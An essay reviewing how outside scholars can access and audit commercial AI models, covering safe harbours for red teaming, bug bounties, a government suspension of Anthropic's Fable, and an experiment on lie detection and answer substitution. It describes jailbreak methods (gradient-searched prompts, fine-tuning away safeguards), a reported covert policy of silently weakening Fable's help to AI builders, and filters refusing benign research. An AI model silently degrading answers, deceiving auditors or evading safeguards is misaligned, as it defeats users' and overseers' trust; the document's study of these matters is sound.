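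Even when a scholar uses a fixed snapshot, the company can change the system prompt or the safety filters around it. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that let outsiders confirm that the model on sale was the one in its published safety tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gave results for "gpt-5-main" without naming the dated snapshot OpenAI had tested, so a scholar can't be sure of testing the same version. Chatbots are even harder to study, because none of the seven developers that ran both a chatbot and an API disclosed which snapshot the chatbot used.

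Researchers outside a company can sometimes detect changes to the models it serves. Chauvin and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, requested the word probabilities for a single token every hour from 189 API endpoints, each of which is one model offered by one service. In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models running on company servers. When they asked some of the services about earlier suspected changes, two replied that they couldn't share details. The method works only where a service returns word probabilities, and many don't, so the results don't show that open-weight models change more often.

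*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method for detecting changes in a model from its replies alone. It uses prompts for which a tiny change in the model causes a large change in the output, as can happen when two possible next tokens are almost tied. The method, tested on 131 endpoints, costs about a thirtieth as much as the alternatives. A scholar without such tools can at least send the same control questions at the start and end of her study. If the replies differ by more than chance would explain, something has probably changed.

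### Filters, rate limits and cost

When a service refuses a request, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) note in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that outsiders have difficulty telling which. This hardly matters for a study of what the public can get from a product, because the filter is part of the product. But it matters a great deal when studying what the model could do without its filters, for instance if someone stole the weights, because a model that refuses every question about hacking may still be very good at it.

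Filters also differ between sellers of the same model. Abraham and Bucknall report that, by default, Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API doesn't. A scholar who tests a model through Azure therefore can't assume that the refusal rate she measures also applies to OpenAI's API.

Cost is a smaller obstacle for simple questions. Repeating Gao and colleagues' race test on one model takes 48,048 queries. If each query uses 600 tokens at $3 per million tokens, the test would cost about $86. At a rate limit of 50 queries a minute, it would take 16 hours. Tests of agents cost far more, since an agent may work on one task for hours. If each attempt costs $5, 1,000 attempts for each of two groups would cost $10,000.

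Better sampling can lower costs. Morla and colleagues cite work by Hartmann and others that reached a given accuracy with up to 40 times fewer queries than a standard sampling method. Some developers also give researchers free credit. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic worth about $1,000 per researcher, which would pay for several hiring audits but few agent studies. Both companies' standard usage policies still applied, so researchers couldn't use the credit for tests that the policies forbade.

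### Bans, lawsuits and the campaign for a safe harbour

Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting benchmarking in their terms of service. That count probably overstates the risk to academics. Only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) prohibit using the service to compete with them, which a law professor auditing a chatbot isn't doing. However, a company could read such a clause broadly. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among the concerns.

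The danger is greater for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws. A red teamer might look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Usage policies often forbid the outputs she is trying to produce, so she may have to violate those policies to test whether the safeguards work.

Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted images. Longpre and colleagues also worried that companies might sue researchers in the United States under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under copyright law's ban on bypassing technical protections. Their examples of researchers facing legal threats came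 mostly from computer security and social media, not AI. But OpenAI had already argued, in its defence against the New York Times, that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

In March 2024, 23 researchers including Longpre proposed that AI companies promise not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow rules on disclosing their findings (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). To tell researchers from criminals, companies could let universities or nonprofits approve accounts in advance, or offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. The researchers also insisted that companies shouldn't be the sole judges of good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an accompanying open letter, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

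OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues thought its scope remained unclear. In June 2024, three of them took the proposal to policymakers (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, 2024). Freedom to Tinker reported that speakers at a workshop that October renewed the call.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour that AI companies can adopt. CyberScoop explained that it followed a 2022 policy under which the US Justice Department stopped seeking criminal charges against good-faith security researchers. A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises not to take legal action over good-faith research and to waive any terms that would interfere with the research.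 The protection covers only research reported to the company while its programme is running, and the statement doesn't explicitly promise to leave accounts open.

HackerOne's definition of good-faith research is also narrower than governance scholars might want. It covers only work whose findings serve mainly to make an AI system or its users safer or more secure. A hiring audit might not qualify, because it mainly protects job applicants, who don't use the system. A study of whether a company misled its customers might not qualify either.

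Developers' own offers mostly reward people for finding particular kinds of flaw. Each entry below has a date because the source documents vary in age.

| Developer | What it offers outside researchers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public rewards for reports of hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information and evasion of account controls (March 2026); a separate biology programme; up to $1,000 in API credit (July 2025) | Jailbreaks fall outside the public programme; the biology programme requires an application and a non-disclosure agreement |
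| Anthropic | Up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works across many harmful biology questions; an email address for other safety reports; about $1,000 in API credit (July 2025) | Only accepted participants receive the biology questions; the legal safe harbour excludes adversarial testing of models (February 2025) |
| Google | Rewards for security flaws (March 2024); mentors for independent safety researchers (July 2025) | Terms restrict competing uses (August 2026) |
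| Meta | A safe harbour for security research (March 2024) | Covers security only, with Meta as the judge of good faith |
| xAI | No mentoring or research funding that the Future of Life Institute could find (July 2025) | Terms restrict competing uses (August 2026) |

OpenAI (2026) bans jailbreak reports but might make an exception if a flaw directly harms users and has a clear fix. OpenAI's biology programme is narrower, and the essay *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* criticises an earlier round for covering only one model in one product for about three months.

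Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* invites people to report jailbreaks by email but excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" from its scope, so a researcher who accepts the invitation can't rely on the policy's promise not to sue. Anthropic also keeps sole discretion over whether someone acted in good faith, which the 2024 proposal specifically opposed. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays well, but Anthropic chooses the participants and the questions. In October 2026, the company revised its usage policy to forbid sustained cruelty toward its models and exempted "model testing and research" from that rule, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*. The exemption doesn't apply to the rest of the policy.

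A suspension can cut a researcher off from more than the model. In late November 2026 several developers reported that Google had suspended their whole accounts, including Gmail, after they used its AI tools. Google admitted that some of the bans were mistakes, according to TechRadar's *‘I'm not risking my Gmail account’*. It has since promised that users who break the rules of Antigravity, its coding tool, will lose access only to that tool, as Sharma (2026) reported in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*. The promise covers only Antigravity, so a scholar testing any Google model would be wise to use an account that doesn't hold her email.

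### When an open-weight model can stand in

Some testers avoid the restrictions on commercial models by running a model themselves. Matt Brown, a security consultant, said he was moving toward his own hardware and alternative models because commercial models' safeguards were overly cautious. He used the open-weight GLM 5.3 to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*. A researcher who has downloaded a model can keep the same version for years, run it without a company's filters and let critics repeat her tests exactly. No company can suspend her account, although the licence may restrict what she does. The licence for Meta's Llama 2, for example, ended a user's rights if the model's outputs became part of intellectual-property litigation.

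Whether results from open-weight models apply to a proprietary model depends on the claim. Methods usually transfer. A scholar can use an open-weight model to check whether her prompts are ambiguous or the order of the candidates affects the ranking, then fix the design before spending money on a commercial service. General mechanisms may transfer too. If further training on a few harmful examples removes the safeguards from several unrelated open-weight models, it is reasonable to suspect that a proprietary model has the same weakness. One open-weight model is enough to show that an effect is possible.

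A rate measured on one model is a poor guide to the rate for another, even when both come from the same company. In Gao and colleagues' audit, Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in the same year, showed no clear gap. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-120b also showed no clear gap, while its proprietary GPT-4o mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points. A model is therefore unlikely to be a reliable substitute for a competitor's.

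A scholar can't use an open-weight model to find out what a particular company's staff knew or how its product behaves, because the product has different filters, different standing instructions and perhaps very different training data. For questions about the product, she can use the open-weight model to form a hypothesis and then test the product itself. If she found a 10-point gap in several open-weight models, about 400 queries per group would give her an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of that size in the product.

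The best open-weight models also trail the best proprietary ones in capability. Researchers often express this lag as the number of months an open-weight model takes to match a score first reached by a proprietary model. The lag can differ between tasks, so an estimate for hacking may be wrong for legal reasoning. It matters little for a hiring audit, because a screening service may well run on a small, cheap model. It matters much more in tests for dangerous capabilities, because an open-weight model's failure at a task is weak evidence that a stronger model would fail too. If the open-weight model succeeds, companies' access rules can no longer contain that ability, because anyone can download the model.

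Running the largest open-weight models is expensive, mainly because their weights take up so much memory. Qwen3.5-397B has 397 billion parameters. At the common precision of two bytes per parameter, the weights alone need about 794 gigabytes, or ten AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Such chips usually come in servers of eight, so a researcher would need two servers. At $3 an hour per chip, renting them would cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month. A model with a trillion parameters would need four servers and cost about $70,000 a month. A one-day audit would cost only about $1,150 on the smaller model and $2,300 on the larger one, so the expense mostly rules out long projects.

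A scholar can halve the memory a model needs by storing each parameter in one byte instead of two, but this may change the model's behaviour. She can often save money by paying a hosting company per token, as Vohra and Ravikiran did for their open-weight models, but the host can then change the model without telling her. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision of the models it ran. Another, Replicate, labelled each version with a code calculated from its contents and kept old versions available, so a critic could later test the same model.

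## Do scholars need frontier models as research tools?

A scholar can also use a model as a research assistant, to summarise bills, sort company documents into categories or look for weaknesses in a draft. She needs only an account and a model good enough for these tasks, but developers may sell access to their best models late or not at all.

### The case for equal access

The essay *Model access for third-parties*, from late June 2026, argues for "model access parity", meaning that outsiders should be able to use roughly the same models as developers' own employees. These outsiders are safety researchers, auditors and others trying to make AI go well, including academic labs and the strategy research group Forethought. The general public and rival developers are not among them.

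The argument starts from the premise that outsiders do important work, and there is some evidence for this. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five large AI companies and leading American universities, and finds that the companies' research concentrates on topics that matter before a model's release. Companies may study problems that arise after release without publishing the results, but outsiders can't build on unpublished work. A commenter on the essay added that most safety researchers now at AI companies will end up as outsiders too, because only one company can be in the lead, and it may restrict its best model to a few employees.

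The second premise is that AI will do much of this work. The author expects outsiders to have billions of dollars to spend on AI labour, perhaps from philanthropy alone. This premise is more speculative, since it assumes AI can do the research well enough for people to rely on it.

The third is that developers' internal models may become far more capable than anything outsiders can use. The author's main worry is that companies will keep their best models to themselves or a few partners, and the second is that they will release them months late. Safeguards, prices and limits on fine-tuning could also widen the gap. When asked, the author guessed there was about a 10 percent chance that the models of mid-2026 would be the last that almost anyone could buy. A commenter found even the possibility surprising, because companies need better products to keep their revenue growing.

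### Where the 60-fold figure comes from

The essay claims that the gap between insiders and outsiders in "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a kind of work, might grow from 2-fold to 60-fold. The author expects public models to trail internal ones by three to six months. The uplift figures are for software research and come from the AI Futures model, a forecast of AI progress. The last column below divides the newest model's uplift by that of each older model.

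| Forecast date | Newest internal model | Model 3 months older | Model 6 months older | Resulting gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8x | 2x | 1.5x | 1.4 to 1.9x |
| February 2029 | 84x | 9x | 3.3x | 9 to 25x |
| May 2029 | 1,700x | 84x | 9x | 20 to 189x |

The gap widens because the forecast is superexponential, meaning the growth rate keeps rising. If uplift instead doubled every six months, outsiders six months behind would always have half the insiders' uplift.

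The figure of 60 doesn't appear in the table, and the author doesn't explain it. The geometric mean of 20 and 189 is about 62, which may be a coincidence. A gap that large depends entirely on explosive progress in 2029. The author put question marks beside the older models' figures for June 2028 and expects the table to overstate the gap, because outsiders mostly work in areas where AI helps less than in software.

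### Which governance tasks would gain

Governance research is probably one of those areas. The essay suggests that AI will probably speed up insiders' work more than it speeds up policy work, conceptual research and other reasoning that is hard to verify. Even if a model were as good at reading statutes as at writing code, it would speed up only part of a typical project.

Suppose a study of how companies handle safety incidents takes 100 working days without AI. Reading and coding documents takes 40 days, and modelling and drafting take 20. The scholar spends the other 40 days holding interviews, waiting for public records and deciding what the evidence means. Suppose also that AI speeds up only the first 60 days, by the factors forecast for February 2029:

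Public model, three months behind: 40 + 60/9 ≈ 46.7 days

Internal model: 40 + 60/84 ≈ 40.7 days

A ninefold gap between the models saves her only six days. If she were instead coding tens of thousands of documents, AI might speed up 95 of the 100 days of work. The study would then take 15.6 days with the public model and 6.1 with the internal one, which is about 2.5 times as fast.

A scholar can test whether she needs a stronger model to code documents by coding 200 clauses by hand, giving the same clauses to a cheap model and an expensive one, and comparing their answers with hers. If the cheap model gets 188 right and the expensive one 192, the choice will hardly matter unless the errors all concern the same company or type of clause. A stronger model may write a more elaborate simulation of, say, a licensing scheme, but the simulation's results will still depend on assumptions that she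 has to defend. A stronger model also could not have given her access to the White House's testing framework before its release.

The time calculation leaves out quality. A stronger model might find an objection to a legal theory that a weaker one would miss at any speed. This seems the best reason for a governance scholar to want a frontier model, but it is also the benefit that is hardest to measure. The researchers who had GPT-6 Astra audit clinical models could check whether it found the flaws they had planted. A legal theorist has no known flaws to check against, so she has to judge for herself whether the objection is any good.

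### Strategy research and the safety filters

*Model access for third-parties* predicted that safeguards would add little to the gap, partly because outside safety researchers hadn't complained about refusals. Several then complained in the comments. One said that safeguards against hacking had become a huge problem for their group's work on controlling AI systems. A Forethought researcher reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 blocked strategy and conceptual work "reasonably often" during about five days of use. The researcher had only been reviewing documents and thinking through arguments, and suspected that filters for dangerous biology caused some of the refusals.

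Another commenter asked Fable about a Forethought paper's claim that the human brain is "undertrained" and was immediately switched to Opus, another Anthropic model. When someone else tried to reproduce the problem, Fable explained the paper, and the filter triggered only when the model began writing about spiking neural networks, a design inspired by biology. The same topic did not trigger the filter through the API.

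These are a handful of anecdotes from people with a reason to complain, and one interpretability researcher had used about 2 million tokens without any problem. The anecdotes still show that a filter can interrupt governance research unrelated to weapons or hacking. The disruption is modest if the service falls back to another model, as it did here, but a scholar should record which model answered each request.

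### Eighteen days without Fable

A government order can cut off access to a research tool more abruptly than a filter can. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June 2026 to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure compliance. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls.

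The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. But Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, and the government had published no evidence that outsiders could use to check the company's account.

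About 100 cybersecurity experts asked the government to reverse the ban (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, feared a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). At least one AI policy scholar, Dean Ball, also complained that the government had literally made his world "dumber", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #2*.

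The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic could redeploy both models, according to MeriTalk. The suspension probably did little damage to most governance research, because Fable had been out for only three days beforehand and Anthropic's other models kept working. A longer suspension in the middle of a project would be more serious. If a scholar had coded 1,000 company policies with Fable and had to code another 1,000 with Opus, any difference between the two halves might come from the switch. She could estimate its effect by having Opus recode 100 of the policies that Fable had coded, provided she had saved Fable's answers.

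If Anthropic had found a way to keep serving Americans, access would have depended on nationality. For example, a French doctoral student at an American university would have lost access to the model while her American supervisor kept it.

### The British committee's warning

British politicians took the suspension as a warning about relying on foreign suppliers. On 7 July 2026, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Science diplomacy* (2026) called for a plan to secure the country's access to critical technology. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, warned that without one Britain risked "having its access cut off at the whim of its partners", quoted in Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). Two days later she told the Commons that the American decision had proved "there is actually a kill switch", according to the transcript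 in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026).

The committee also cited later limits on access to OpenAI's newest models, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. The committee used the Anthropic case to attack the government's idea of sovereignty as leverage, which holds that Britain can have a sovereign capability without owning every layer of the technology (Computer Weekly). Oxford researchers gave MPs a similar warning the same week (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026).

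The warning is reasonable, but the committee hadn't studied how scientists use AI models. It began its inquiry in April 2025, more than a year before the suspension, and chose health, quantum technology and space as its examples, as Onwurah explained in the Commons. The committee recommended that the government define technological sovereignty and identify its main dependencies, but it would take years to get from there to a British frontier model. Such a model would protect British scholars from US government decisions, but their own government could still cut off access, just as a US government order cut American scholars off from Fable. For an individual scholar, a downloaded open-weight model is a more practical fallback, even if it is less capable.

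### Using Claude to study Anthropic

Another problem with using a developer's model to study that developer is that the company controls how well the model works. When Anthropic released Fable, it disclosed in the system card that the model would identify requests aimed at developing frontier language models and make its help less effective without telling the user. Willison (2026) quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. He objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

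*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic quickly dropped the secrecy after researchers accused it of "secret sabotage". The company apologised and promised to make the safeguards visible, though Willison would have preferred it to abandon them. The policy shows that a developer can weaken a model's answers on chosen topics in a way that users would struggle to notice. It isn't evidence that Claude gives worse help to Anthropic's critics, because it was aimed at people building AI.

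A model might also favour its maker without anyone having planned it, for instance because its training data included the company's own account of itself. A scholar can test for this before relying on the model. Suppose she collects 400 passages about safety practices and asks Claude whether each meets a fixed standard, once with Anthropic named as the company and once with OpenAI. In 36 cases only the Anthropic version passes, and in 8 only the OpenAI version does:

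gap = (36 − 8)/400 = 7 percentage points

SE ≈ √(36 + 8)/400 ≈ 1.7 percentage points

A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But Claude's grades might reflect information about the two companies' records, as a well-informed human reader's might. So she repeats the test with a model from a third developer, and the counts are 20 and 12, a gap of 2 points. The remaining 5 points (95 percent interval roughly 0.6 to 9.4) suggest that Claude favours Anthropic. But the third developer's model may have its own bias, and a bias in grading passages may not carry over to summarising a lawsuit.

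For routine coding, she can remove the company names, have models from two developers code the passages, and read the ones where they disagree. Both models may share a bias, and distinctive wording may still reveal the company, so she should also check a random sample of the passages where they agree.

Confidential material needs more care. With Fable, Anthropic began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. If a scholar interviewed Anthropic employees in confidence and then asked Fable to summarise the transcripts, she would be giving their words to their employer. She could instead use an open-weight model on her own computer or read the transcripts herself.

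## How much does access to a model's internals improve an audit?

A scholar with a paid account can test a model's replies, but she normally can't see its activations or weights. How much this weakens her audit depends on what she wants to find. She hardly needs the internals to measure whether a model treats two groups differently, but she may need them to catch a company that passes off one answer as another. The best evidence for this dates only from late 2026, and earlier arguments about access relied mostly on what researchers said they needed and what each technique could do in principle.

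### What researchers used in 2023

In 2023 Bucknall and Trager collected 66 papers on AI safety and recorded what kind of model access each relied on. They started with papers that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and three other AI organisations had published since 2020, then added papers that cited them. They also interviewed 12 AI researchers.

The access researchers needed varied greatly by research area. Of the 15 papers that evaluated models' abilities or safety, five used only an API. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, which tries to explain how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, relied on an API alone. One interviewee said that for this work "you'd need everything". But the interviewees thought interpretability was at a very early stage, and one was fairly sure that no current approach could support confident claims about safety.

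Access also depended on where people worked. Researchers studied only models that they or their employer had built in 26 of the 37 papers from private firms, but in just one of the 18 academic papers. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that a lack of access to suitable models could stop a project from going ahead.

They lacked some simple information. One author attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had never had such training. A sentence in the developer's documentation would have prevented the mistake, but more queries to the model probably wouldn't have.

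The survey is good evidence of what safety researchers used, but weaker evidence of how useful access is. Researchers who have the weights may use them for convenience, and those who want them may overestimate how much they would help. The sample also had no category for legal or policy research.

### The case against black-box audits

In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Google had told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. They based their own argument on a review of existing research rather than a new experiment.

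A language model can receive far too many inputs for anyone to try them all. A query can reveal a failure, but without further assumptions about the model, no finite number of queries can prove that there are none. An auditor therefore has to guess which inputs matter, and her guesses affect what she finds.

Gradients reduce the guesswork in the search. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether any prompt will get a model to start answering a harmful request. With gradients, she can estimate which changes to her prompt would make that answer more likely. She tries the most promising changes, keeps the best one and repeats. The resulting prompt may look like gibberish, so someone writing prompts by hand would be very unlikely to find it.

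Fine-tuning also helps auditors find abilities that a model still has but refuses to use. In several studies in the review, fine-tuning language models on a few harmful examples almost entirely removed their safeguards. An auditor who can fine-tune a model can therefore check whether the developer has removed a dangerous ability or only hidden it.

Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the test questions can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its answers helps little, because a language model's stated reasons tend not to match how it reached the answer.

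These are strong reasons to think internals can help, but they don't show that every audit needs them. Much of the evidence on gradients comes from image models, where a program can adjust each pixel slightly. Text is harder to adjust this way, and the review acknowledges that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks on language models. Researchers found several of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using the internals of an open model to write a prompt, then trying the same prompt on the proprietary model. An outsider can do that without the company's help. Three of the review's authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates frontier models and so stands to benefit from deeper access.

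The review also did not estimate how much each kind of access improves an audit, or whether an auditor could get the same improvement by sending more queries.

### An experiment with three resources

In a preprint of 25 November 2026, Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much access to a model's internals improves an audit. They varied an auditor's access to the model, the amount of data she could collect from it and her computing capacity, then recorded how well she did with each combination.

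The researchers trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do these audits in place of a human. The probe received whatever information its access level allowed and produced a verdict, such as "this reply is a lie". The number of parameters in the probe represented computing capacity.

A neural network computes its output in steps called layers. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. At the lowest access level, the probe received only the model's output. The next level added the raw score or word probabilities used to produce that output, and each further level added the activations of one more hidden layer, starting with the one nearest the output.

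The results can be drawn as level curves, like the contour lines on a map. Each curve joins combinations of resources that produce an equally good audit. Suppose an auditor makes the same average error with 100 queries and no internals as she does with 40 queries and access to one hidden layer. Both combinations lie on the same curve, and at that point the layer replaces 60 queries. If adding layers never moves her to a better curve, she gains nothing from deeper access.

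For audits that estimate a number, Goyal and colleagues used the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average distance between the estimate and the truth:

MAE = (|estimate₁ − truth₁| + … + |estimate_N − truth_N|) / N

If three models have true gaps of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and the auditor estimates 0.12, 0.15 and 0.31, her errors are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01. The MAE is the average of these errors, about 0.027, and a lower MAE means more accurate estimates.

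The metric for audits that sort replies into two types was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

They ran every combination 64 times with different random choices. Their level curves use the best of the 64 runs, which inflates the scores for the same reason that publishing the best of many private models inflated companies' rankings on Chatbot Arena. The lie-detection scores below are averages, so they avoid this problem.

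### Measuring unequal treatment

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, such as their loan approval rates.

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models on artificial data. They rewarded some for a large gap and penalised others for one, which produced a wide range of gaps. They trained the probe on 1,155 of these models, then used it to estimate the gaps of others outside that training set, using 4 to 100 queries per estimate.

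Deeper access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe had at least about 10,000 parameters, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. With 100 queries and a large probe, the predictions alone gave quite accurate estimates.

A reduction of 0.02 could matter to a scholar looking for a gap of 2 percentage points. But she would normally send far more than 100 queries, and a sample as large as the one in Gao and colleagues' hiring audit leaves very little sampling error for deeper access to remove. She also wouldn't need a probe, because she could subtract one group's average from the other's.

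### Catching substituted answers

In the second task, the developer cheats. The auditor submits an input, such as a loan application, and the developer returns the model's response to a different one. A company might do this to look fairer during an audit than it is in practice.

Goyal and colleagues used another 1,500 small models and made the substitution hard to spot. For each input, they chose the most similar input that the model put in the opposite category with about the same confidence. The probe took the original input and the reported response and predicted whether they belonged together.

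With only the yes-or-no prediction, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however much data or computing capacity the probe had, because a "yes" looks the same whichever application it belongs to. Averaged over all amounts of data and probe sizes, the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, while the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retained more information about which input the model had processed.

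These gains bring the average to roughly 0.7, so even with every layer visible, the probes got about three pairs in ten wrong. That average includes probes that trained on only one example from each model and learned almost nothing. Accuracy improved with more examples, up to about 100 per model.

The result also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In another version, the researchers substituted the most similar input that had the opposite prediction, regardless of confidence. Those inputs tended to be borderline cases with raw scores close to zero, so the raw score alone was enough to detect the substitution almost perfectly. A rule that gave auditors only raw scores might therefore catch only developers that ignore confidence when choosing substitutes.

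### Detecting lies

The third task used four real language models, all open-weight: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B ("B" stands for billion parameters). The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a dataset of honest and dishonest replies.

In the main test, a user asked whether a simple statement was true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city. The system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. In one lie, Llama replied that Bishkek was a type of Kyrgyz food. A reply counted as a lie only if the model had answered the same question correctly under neutral instructions. The probe received the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

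Goyal and colleagues found that 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave an average AUROC of 0.90, while 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.92. Using 3,000 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.98. The first layer added 0.13 on average, and each later layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

The score of 0.90 used word probabilities, which many services don't provide, so it is not quite a black-box result. With the text alone, 3,000 transcripts gave a score of 0.86. Interpolating between the published averages suggests that a probe with word probabilities would reach 0.86 with about 800 transcripts, roughly 2,200 fewer.

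The averages also hide large differences between the models:

| Model | Text only, 3,000 transcripts | Text and word probabilities, 3,000 transcripts | One hidden layer as well, 100 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Llama 70B | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 |
| Average | 0.863 | 0.904 | 0.924 |

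Qwen was the only model on which a hidden layer with few transcripts clearly beat many transcripts without a hidden layer. The advantage was small on Llama, there was no real difference on Gemma, and the hidden layer with few transcripts did worse on Mistral. Without Qwen, the averages for the last two columns would be almost equal, so the finding that more data can't replace access depends heavily on one model. The evidence that access helps when the amount of data stays the same is much stronger, since one hidden layer improved the score for all four models.

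However, the experiment probably underestimates what an auditor can do with text. The probe received only a compressed count of the tokens in each question and reply, without their order. Every lie in this test was a wrong answer to a simple factual question, so a person with an encyclopaedia could have caught nearly all of them without seeing any internals.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of lies and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest replies. If 100 of 10,000 replies are lies, it flags 90 lies and 990 honest replies, so about 8 percent of the flagged replies are lies. A scholar could use such a detector to choose which replies to read, but she couldn't report the number of flags as the number of lies.

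### When the lies change

Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on three kinds of lie they hadn't trained them on. In the first, a user states a harmful purpose and asks whether the model knows the answer to a dangerous question, and the model falsely denies knowing it. In the second, the model gives a different answer to a multiple-choice question than it gives under neutral conditions. In the third, the model describes its character as the opposite of how it normally describes it.

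With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. On the multiple-choice lies, where the whole reply is a single letter, probes trained on 3,000 transcripts did no better than guessing for Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47).

More information sometimes made the probes worse. On the multiple-choice lies, probes scored highest when they had word probabilities and modestly lower when they also had hidden layers. Increasing the training transcripts from 100 to 3,000 reduced the average score on new lies by 0.015 to 0.028 at every level of access that included a hidden layer, although it helped with some combinations of model and lie.

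More access can make an audit worse if the auditor doesn't know which information to ignore. In the training examples, nearly every lie followed an instruction to deceive. The probe wasn't given that instruction, but the model was, so the activations may have contained traces of it. A probe could then score well by detecting the instruction to lie, which would be useless when a model lies for another reason. Consistent with this, Llama's score fell least on lies about its own character, where the system prompt could also contain an instruction to lie.

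Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. That may be right for a skilled evaluator with enough time, but these results suggest that more access can make a detector less reliable if its users test it only on the kind of lie it was trained on. A company that advertises a lie detector with an AUROC of 0.99 should also report how it performs on other kinds of lies.

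### What the outputs can't show

The three tasks gave different results largely because the auditor was trying to find out something different in each. A fairness gap depends only on a model's outputs, so an auditor who could see every output would know the gap exactly. Each additional query brings her closer to the answer, while access to the internals can at best help her estimate outputs she hasn't yet seen.

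A yes-or-no output doesn't show which input a company gave the model, so it can't show on its own whether the company substituted an answer. Under the definition in Liars' Bench, whether a reply is a lie depends on what the model would have said under other conditions, and a single reply often doesn't reveal that.

Sometimes an outsider can get the missing fact by asking more questions. Liars' Bench established what each model "believed" by questioning it separately under neutral conditions, and a scholar with an API account can do the same. If a model tells a self-described criminal that it doesn't know an answer but gives the answer to a neutral user, she has found the contradiction without seeing any activations. Goyal and colleagues ran their probe on finished transcripts, which left no way to ask follow-up questions. An auditor who suspects a company of substituting answers could submit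 the same inputs through an ordinary customer account that the company doesn't know is hers and compare the results.

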